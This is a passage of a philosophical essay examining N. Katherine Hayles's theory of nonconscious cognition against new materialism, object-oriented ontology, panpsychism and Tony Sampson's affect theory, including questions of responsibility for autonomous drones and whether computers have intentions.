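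The choice of list also affects who is blamed. Bennett concludes that moral responsibility fits such a federation of actants "only loosely" and that blame "will not quite stick". She reports that FirstEnergy's spokesman, trying to play down the company's part, said that any analysis should take account of large unplanned movements of power. He was right about the physics, but the example shows how useful the idea of distributed agency can be to a company under suspicion. Bennett still calls the exposure of hidden human motives "indispensable" for holding officials to the law, but thinks critics rely on it too much.

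### Grosz and the meaning of "force"

Hayles complains that the Deleuzians don't distinguish enough between the things they describe. In *Unthought* she quotes a passage in which Elizabeth Grosz draws on Deleuze's concept of force. She grants that it is eloquent, but finds it "extremely imprecise about the nature of 'force'" and objects that it ignores differences between forces that scientists have studied extensively. This matters to her larger argument because, if one word covers gravity, natural selection and desire, the difference between a storm and a tree is lost without any argument for dropping it.

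Hayles also prefers positions with empirical support because without it, she writes, nobody can tell what is actually the case from "ideologically driven fantasy". She finds it hard to match Deleuzian terms such as "deterritorialization", roughly the loosening of settled arrangements, to anything in computing.

Hayles still credits the Deleuzian approach with a better appreciation of how nonliving technical objects can produce surprises, open up new possibilities and change the assemblages they belong to. She offers her own framework as an addition that can analyze more precisely how such assemblages are organized. New materialists have taken her challenge seriously. *Nonconscious Affect*, a later chapter on the field, treats it as the most notable of several challenges from the cognitive side.

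Daniel Punday, who reviewed *Unthought* for electronic book review, objects that Hayles criticizes Grosz's use of Deleuze without engaging with Deleuze directly. He thinks this leaves it unclear whether Deleuze's theory is imprecise or whether the problem lies in applying it to scientific questions. His larger objection is that concepts change when they move between disciplines. He takes this from the cultural theorist Mieke Bal, who suggests asking what a concept can do in its new setting as well as how to define it. "Force" may serve different purposes in physics and philosophy, so a philosopher who ignores the physicist's distinctions isn't necessarily wrong.

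Punday sees the same habit in Hayles's chapter on the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell. The two disagreed about how far rationality pervades everyday skills, such as opening a door without thinking. Hayles finds it remarkable that neither cited any experiments. Punday replies that philosophers work largely by criticizing earlier arguments and devising thought experiments. He also notes that Hayles wants science to settle disputes like this one, but insists elsewhere in the book that every description depends on a theory.

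Punday is right that a criticism of Grosz doesn't automatically apply to Deleuze. But his defence of travelling concepts helps new materialism less than it seems to. If "force" has a purely philosophical meaning, physics can't refute what Grosz says about it, but it also can't support her claims about actual storms or organisms. If she means to explain what those things do, the scientific distinctions are relevant. Bennett's account of the blackout shows that a new materialist can respect such distinctions, because it depends on the difference between active and reactive power.

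### Who answers for a drone

In the opening chapter of *Unthought*, Hayles asks whether the device, the people who set it in motion or the manufacturer is responsible when an autonomous drone or robot soldier kills someone. Even a piloted drone makes many small adjustments by itself, such as those that keep it level. It also belongs to a cognitive assemblage that can include tactical commanders, lawyers and presidential staff. An autonomous drone would take over more of the decisions in this existing assemblage.

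Bennett describes how English law, from about 1200 until 1846, treated an object that accidentally killed or injured someone, such as a falling knife or a runaway carriage, as a "deodand", a thing to be given to God. The owner surrendered it to the crown, which used or sold it to compensate for the harm. This let courts deal with deaths for which no one was morally to blame. A drone that selects its own target is a harder case, because it has interpreted information about the person it kills, and people designed it to do so.

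But calling the drone an actor doesn't make it morally responsible. Choice in Hayles's sense doesn't require free will, and her actors include trees and bacteria, which nobody holds morally responsible. BSLS's *Hayles, N. Katherine, Unthought* (2018) notes that she is careful to maintain an ethical imperative for humans, since nonconscious cognition interacts with consciousness. Identifying the cognizers doesn't guarantee a remedy either. In her chapter on high-frequency trading, Hayles doubts that regulation could solve the problems caused by algorithms that trade in milliseconds, because finance is so entangled with them. Punday finds this too pessimistic, and points out that Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton both proposed a tax in 2016 that would have reduced such trading.

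Still, investigators can start from her distinction. They can ask what the drone's sensors detected, how its software classified the target, what the commander knew and how the lawyers read the rules. If the software misclassified a wedding party as a military convoy, that error is part of the explanation for the deaths. But the software can't pay compensation or go to prison, so investigators would also have to ask who tested it, who approved it and who deployed it.

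## Whether objects have experience: object-oriented ontology and affect theory

A drone has sensors and software, so it makes sense to ask how the world appears to it. It's less clear that this question makes sense for a rock, and Hayles hasn't always given the answer her definition of cognition would suggest. In her 2014 essay on what she calls object-oriented inquiry, she concludes that every real object, even an inanimate one, possesses "its own experience of the world". She reaches this conclusion in an argument with Harman and with Ian Bogost, a media theorist and game designer who applies Harman's philosophy to things such as cameras.

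### Infinite withdrawal

Harman says that objects not only have hidden sides but withdraw infinitely, so even years of studying cotton would bring a chemist no nearer to its essence. Bogost (2012), in *Alien Phenomenology, or What It's Like to Be a Thing*, shares Harman's view that all things exist equally, but still wants to describe how they encounter one another. He takes his problem from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that someone could know all about a bat's senses and behaviour without knowing what it is like to be a bat. Bogost extends this to every object. He concludes that we can approach an alien experience only through metaphor, and calls the resulting descriptions caricatures because they openly distort what they describe. The reviewer Alexandre points out that even the word "like" in Bogost's title suggests a simile.

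One of Bogost's caricatures compares how the human eye and the image sensor in a Sigma digital camera respond to dim light. Hayles thinks it is wonderful but notes that it draws heavily on engineering, although Bogost and Harman both reject "scientific naturalism". She thinks Harman's fear of reduction is exaggerated, since most scientists accept that cells show effects that can't be seen by looking at molecules.

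Her objections to the theory itself begin with "allure". Harman treats one object's response to another's allure as aesthetic, which gives cotton and flame something like an aesthetic experience of each other. Hayles asks what this experience could consist of and, since nobody can say, finds the theory "devoid of content" outside the human case. A chemist can explain that heat breaks the cotton down into gases, which burn and produce more heat. Adding that the flame found the cotton alluring explains nothing further. Harman could answer that he never promised to describe the experience, because experience withdraws like everything else. But then it's hard to see why anyone should think the cotton experiences anything.

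Hayles also thinks that Harman and Bogost overlook resistance, which she met every day as a chemist. She borrows an account of it from Andrew Pickering, who studies scientific practice. A researcher asks a question about an object, the object doesn't behave as expected, and the researcher changes the question and meets a new difficulty. Hayles thinks negative results are decisive in a way that positive ones are not. For example, if a sample's spectrum lacks the two yellow lines of sodium, the chemist can rule out sodium. In her view, knowledge of objects therefore grows, whereas infinite withdrawal implies that nobody can ever know any more or any less about anything.

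This is a good objection to the claim that knowledge never grows, but it doesn't refute infinite withdrawal. Someone who calculates more digits of pi knows more than before, even though infinitely many digits remain. Hayles distinguishes an object's "physicality", which is potentially infinite and unknowable in its totality, from its "materiality", the physical qualities that people pick out for their own reasons. She also grants that we know objects relative to other objects and never in their essence. Harman could accept nearly all of this and say that the chemist has learned a great deal about what cotton does to other things. He and Hayles would still disagree about whether an object has an essence beyond what it does to other things.

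### Relations inside objects

Hayles's last objection is about relations. Harman says that a relation between two objects can itself become an object, and she asks how objects and relations then differ. Harman explains his distrust of relations in reply to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that everything is present in everything else. Harman argues that if a thing were only its current relations, "there is no reason why anything would ever change", so it must have something beyond them.

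Hayles says this makes no sense to her. In a system full of feedback loops, a small disturbance can spread a long way, so more connections tend to bring more change. In the solar system, for example, every planet pulls on every other, and none stands still. Harman might answer that the planets' masses and velocities are the reserve he has in mind, since positions alone don't determine where the planets go next. But astronomers can work out both, so this reserve wouldn't be hidden. Hayles also sides with the critic Steven Shaviro, who points out that Whitehead allowed for degrees of relevance. A dust storm on Mars has some relation to the journal that published her essay, but a negligible one.

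Hayles worries, on practical grounds, that treating relations as sealed inside objects hides how a system works. For instance, an engineer who treated the 2003 blackout as one object would miss how each failed line overloaded the next.

Hayles had been harsher in a lecture the year before. According to Watten's notes in *Speculative Realism and Speculative Finance* (2013), she called Harman's argument about change "nonsense" and compared his objects to financial derivatives. Banks had packaged mortgages in so many layers that buyers could no longer tell what they owned, and she saw the same obscure contents and hidden relations in Harman's philosophy. Watten agreed with her about relations but doubted the comparison, because finance seemed to him entirely relational. A resemblance to derivatives wouldn't show that Harman is wrong, and the 2014 essay is better for leaving out the comparison.

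Neither Harman nor Bogost appears to have answered Hayles in print. Harman's *Skirmishes*, a book of replies to his critics, responds to Shaviro and seven others but has no chapter on Hayles. He comes closest in *Materialism is Not the Solution* (Harman, 2014), a reply to Jane Bennett, who had suggested attending to objects and relations in turn, a proposal Hayles cites with approval. Harman argues that Bennett favours a unified matter-energy and cannot reach the balanced standpoint she claims. Even if he is right about Bennett, Hayles's point about feedback doesn't depend on such a view of matter.

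### From a squid to a rock

Hayles's own method starts with substantial scientific or technical knowledge of a thing. The inquirer then imagines how that thing encounters the world, while remembering that the result is only an analogy. Her model is the philosopher Vilém Flusser, who wrote a treatise on the vampire squid in 1981. Flusser got some of the biology badly wrong, giving the animal a diameter of up to 20 metres when 20 centimetres would be large, but Hayles still learned from his comparison. The squid signals with colours on its skin and shapes clouds of ink. Because it cannot make lasting objects, Flusser imagines that it would trust only its eggs to preserve information. This leads Hayles to suspect that a philosophy devoted to objects may have an unnoticed human bias, since humans are unusually fascinated by durable things.

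Hayles accepts the paradox that human imagination may be the only way past a human-centred view. She says people need this ability more than most creatures do because they are more inclined to think themselves special.

The method works well for squid, and Hayles applies similar reasoning to lions, image sensors and devices that read radio tags. Most of these organisms and devices would count as cognizers under her later definition. She never tries the method on a rock, and if she did, she would face the question she put to Harman about the cotton, because geology can describe how a rock forms and weathers but offers no obvious starting point for imagining its outlook.

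Hayles didn't simply change her mind between 2014, when she granted experience to objects, and *Unthought*, because her other essay from that spring, *Cognition Everywhere*, already denied that glaciers have any cognition. One way to reconcile the two essays is to treat experience as wider than cognition, so that everything has experience but only organisms and some machines interpret anything. This is logically consistent, but whether it is plausible depends on what "experience" means.

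If "experience" means feeling, the position that objects have experience fits badly with Hayles's later work. In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, she equates conscious awareness with "phenomenological subjective experience". She also told Damiani that conscious life forms make up only about five or ten percent of the planet's biomass, so rocks would have feelings that most living things lack.

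If "experience" means only that each thing undergoes events in its own way, as when an engineer says that a beam experiences stress, the conflict disappears. Hayles offers a similar paraphrase, "the ways nonhuman objects have of being in the world". But she also credits inanimate objects with "world views" and says that every object may have a right to its experience. A worldview sounds much like an umwelt, which in her later writing belongs to cognizers. The weaker reading therefore removes the conflict for the 2014 essay's conclusion, but not for all of its language.

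Shaviro takes the stronger reading as far as panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. In a 2011 paper that Hayles quotes, he argues that if thought, feeling or experience need not be conscious, we might "abandon the demarcation between mind and matter altogether". *Shaviro on panpsychism* (2012), a set of notes on a later lecture, reports that he asked what it is like to be a rock. *Integrating Panpsychism and Eliminativism in Processual Panentheism* (2011) accepts his premise that philosophers who stop defining reality by its relation to human thought must either eliminate thought or find experience everywhere, and adds that there is no middle ground.

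*Unthought* occupies something like that middle ground. Hayles accepts that cognition need not be conscious, but denies that matter in general has it. These positions are consistent because a cognitive process can be unconscious and still require alternatives to choose from and a purpose to serve.

### Sampson's questions

When Hayles and Sampson discussed *Unthought* in 2018, Sampson suspected she hadn't moved far enough from the idea of the brain as a computer. She had replaced symbols with signs, but still spoke of storing, processing and transmitting information. He asked where in the brain this happens, and whether an fMRI scan could show it. He was drawn to a playful alternative from the neuroscientist M. R. Bennett and the philosopher P. M. S. Hacker, who compare the brain to an ocean, with waves and rhythms instead of messages.

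Hayles replied that biosemioticians don't impose signs on biology from outside. The proteins on a cell membrane, for example, fold in ways that let them detect alien bacteria, and their response signals to the cell that the bacteria are foreign and need attacking. Cells do this work locally, and the signals that reach higher levels never reflect all of it. She saw some promise in the ocean metaphor but thought Deleuzian rhetoric had obscured it.

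Hayles's reply explains how a sign can matter to a cell without being a symbol in a code, but it doesn't answer Sampson's question about where signs are in the brain. He is also right that she keeps the vocabulary of information. That is a fault only if the vocabulary misdescribes what cells do, and the membrane example suggests that it can describe their activity quite well.

They then turned to affect. Hayles had complained in *Unthought* that new materialists leave out consciousness and cognition, and so miss the part matter plays in producing them. Sampson answered that new materialists include consciousness but give it a weaker position. In his account, the body registers an intensity, which meets traces of earlier feelings and then emerges as a conscious emotion, and only the emotion is cognitive. He cited Shaviro, who, following Whitehead, holds that a plant can feel light or warmth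 without concepts, intentions or any idea of itself.

Hayles agreed that the body processes a great deal before we become conscious of it, but she counts affective responses as forms of cognition and says that plants do have intentions. She also pointed out that the terms are confusing, since Damasio uses "emotion" for what Shaviro calls "affect." She said that whether these bodily processes are cognitive depends on how one defines cognition. Much of this disagreement is therefore verbal, but whether anything can feel without interpreting is a substantive question. Her definition can't settle it because it doesn't address feeling.

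The difference matters more for computers. Sampson and Hayles agree that a computer can read or simulate an emotion but cannot feel one. Sampson concludes that the comparison between computers and brains is weak, while Hayles concludes that a theory built on affect will have trouble explaining what computers do. She prefers to call the comparison a homology, which she considers stricter than an analogy, and illustrates it with the forelimbs of a human, a lion and a whale. But biologists call those limbs homologous because they come from a common ancestor, whatever each animal uses them for. They use "analogy" for similar functions without a common origin, so Sampson's term is more accurate. Hayles can still compare the functions of computers and brains, but calling the comparison a homology doesn't make it stricter.

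Sampson also said that if a computer developed intentions of its own, we wouldn't recognize them. Hayles replied that computers develop such intentions all the time and that their programmers know it. Her example is Dragon Dictate, which uses a speaker's corrections to improve its transcription of that person's voice. Sampson uses "its own" to mean an intention that nobody gave the computer, while Hayles uses it to mean one that guides what the computer does.

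### The storm and the processor

Hayles answers Sampson's example of a storm that decides by saying that the storm's behaviour is just the resultant of the forces on it. Taken literally, this answer applies to computers too. A processor's behaviour is the resultant of the forces on the charges in its circuits, and engineers design it to be far more predictable than a storm. If a complete physical explanation ruled out choice, neither computers nor bacteria would choose anything.

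As with the bacterium that swims into a toxin, the difference has to be that a physical explanation leaves out the mistake. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some division problems, because a table in the chip lacked a few entries. Every transistor obeyed the laws of physics, and even with a complete record of the voltages, one could identify the mistake only by knowing that the circuit was supposed to divide. A physical account of the storm leaves out nothing comparable. This preserves Hayles's distinction, but Deacon's objection applies again, because Intel's engineers decided what the circuit was for.

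Hayles later made her test for organisms stricter in *Cognitive Modes*. Their behaviour must show that they sense, interpret, respond flexibly, anticipate and learn. She also excludes devices that run only on automatic feedback, which would rule out a thermostat and probably a simple heating program. However, she argues that large language models have cognitive capabilities.

Flexibility alone wouldn't exclude the storm, whose path varies with conditions. One of Hayles's examples suggests that a behavior's results must also help explain why it occurs. The biologist Karen Warkentin found that tree frog embryos can hatch early when a snake attacks, and saw some burst out of eggs already in the snake's mouth. Embryos that could do this survived and passed the ability on, so the benefit is part of the reason they do it. A storm may gain strength over warmer water, but, as with the river's course,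 that result doesn't help explain why it went there. A program is like the frog in this respect, because its programmers chose what it does for its results.

Sampson's storm responds to sea temperatures that human technologies have affected, and he wants his account to include that human role. He can include it without calling the storm's turn a decision, by saying that human activity warmed the sea and the warmer sea changed the storm.

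### Stones that feel

Sampson (2020) returns to the dispute in *Affect, Cognition and the Neurosciences*, where he accuses Hayles of replacing a human-centred humanities with a "neurocentric posthumanities". In his view, she starts from a model of the human brain and then looks for similar abilities in plants and machines. He finds her talk of cognition rising through levels as vague as the "forces" she criticizes in others. He also suggests that if human actions have released forces beyond human control, as she says, an ethical response might be to count those forces among the things that make sense of the world.

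The charge of neurocentrism is fair to Hayles's account of human cognition, which relies heavily on Damasio, but less fair to her account of other organisms. In the first chapter of *Unthought*, she draws on cognitive biology, which looks for cognition in all organisms, including single cells, which have no brain. One of its main theorists, Ladislav Kováč, argues that even a one-celled organism must have "a certain minimal knowledge" of its environment, which it carries in its structure. As for the ethical point, people can respect a storm, prepare for it and stop making such storms worse without believing that it makes sense of anything.

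In *Nonconscious Affect*, Sampson adds that Hayles's division leaves matter "inert and deadened". But her glaciers and tsunamis are far from inert, even though they don't interpret anything. Sampson follows Whitehead, who refused to divide nature into mindful experience and matter. On this view, experience belongs to events and doesn't require a human subject or even a body. Sampson concludes that "objects can experience subjects". A smart device might feel its user in Whitehead's sense, as a stone senses the warmth of the sun.

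Many followers of Whitehead would hesitate to say that the stone has experience. They regard it as an aggregate whose smallest constituents may have some slight experience but which has none as a whole. Sampson's comparison also leaves out a physical difference that Hayles discusses in *Cognitive Modes*, drawing on Chris Fields and Michael Levin. A bacterium has to spend energy to detect a chemical gradient, so they argue that it will detect only differences it can act on. A stone spends no energy when it gets warm. A smart sensor also needs power, and its designers made it detect whatever someone wanted to know about, so in this respect it is more like the bacterium. Even if everything feels in Whitehead's sense, one still has to explain why the sensor sends an alert and the stone doesn't.

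Sampson's approach may suit his purpose better than Hayles's would. He studies how social media and other products affect people's feelings before they notice. Thinking of the device as experiencing the user can help with that, though he can do this without deciding whether stones feel.

### Is Hayles a panpsychist?

In electronic book review, the journal's headnote to Deena Larsen's 2026 review of *Bacteria to AI* refers to the "panpsychic realities" of Hayles's views on cognition. Larsen never uses the word "panpsychic" in the review itself. She mentions minerals only when she says that the physical world and the origins of life have shaped the world we know. When she asks what has cognition, her examples are bacteria, cells, trees and bees, and she quotes Hayles as saying that "all biological life forms have cognitive capabilities". This view leaves out rocks and doesn't require the organisms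 to be conscious, so it isn't panpsychism.

Larsen also quotes Hayles's hope that humans will act as guardians for "the welfare of all cognitive beings, biological as well as technical". In 2014 Hayles had suggested that every real object has a right to its own experience, which is much closer to what the headnote describes.
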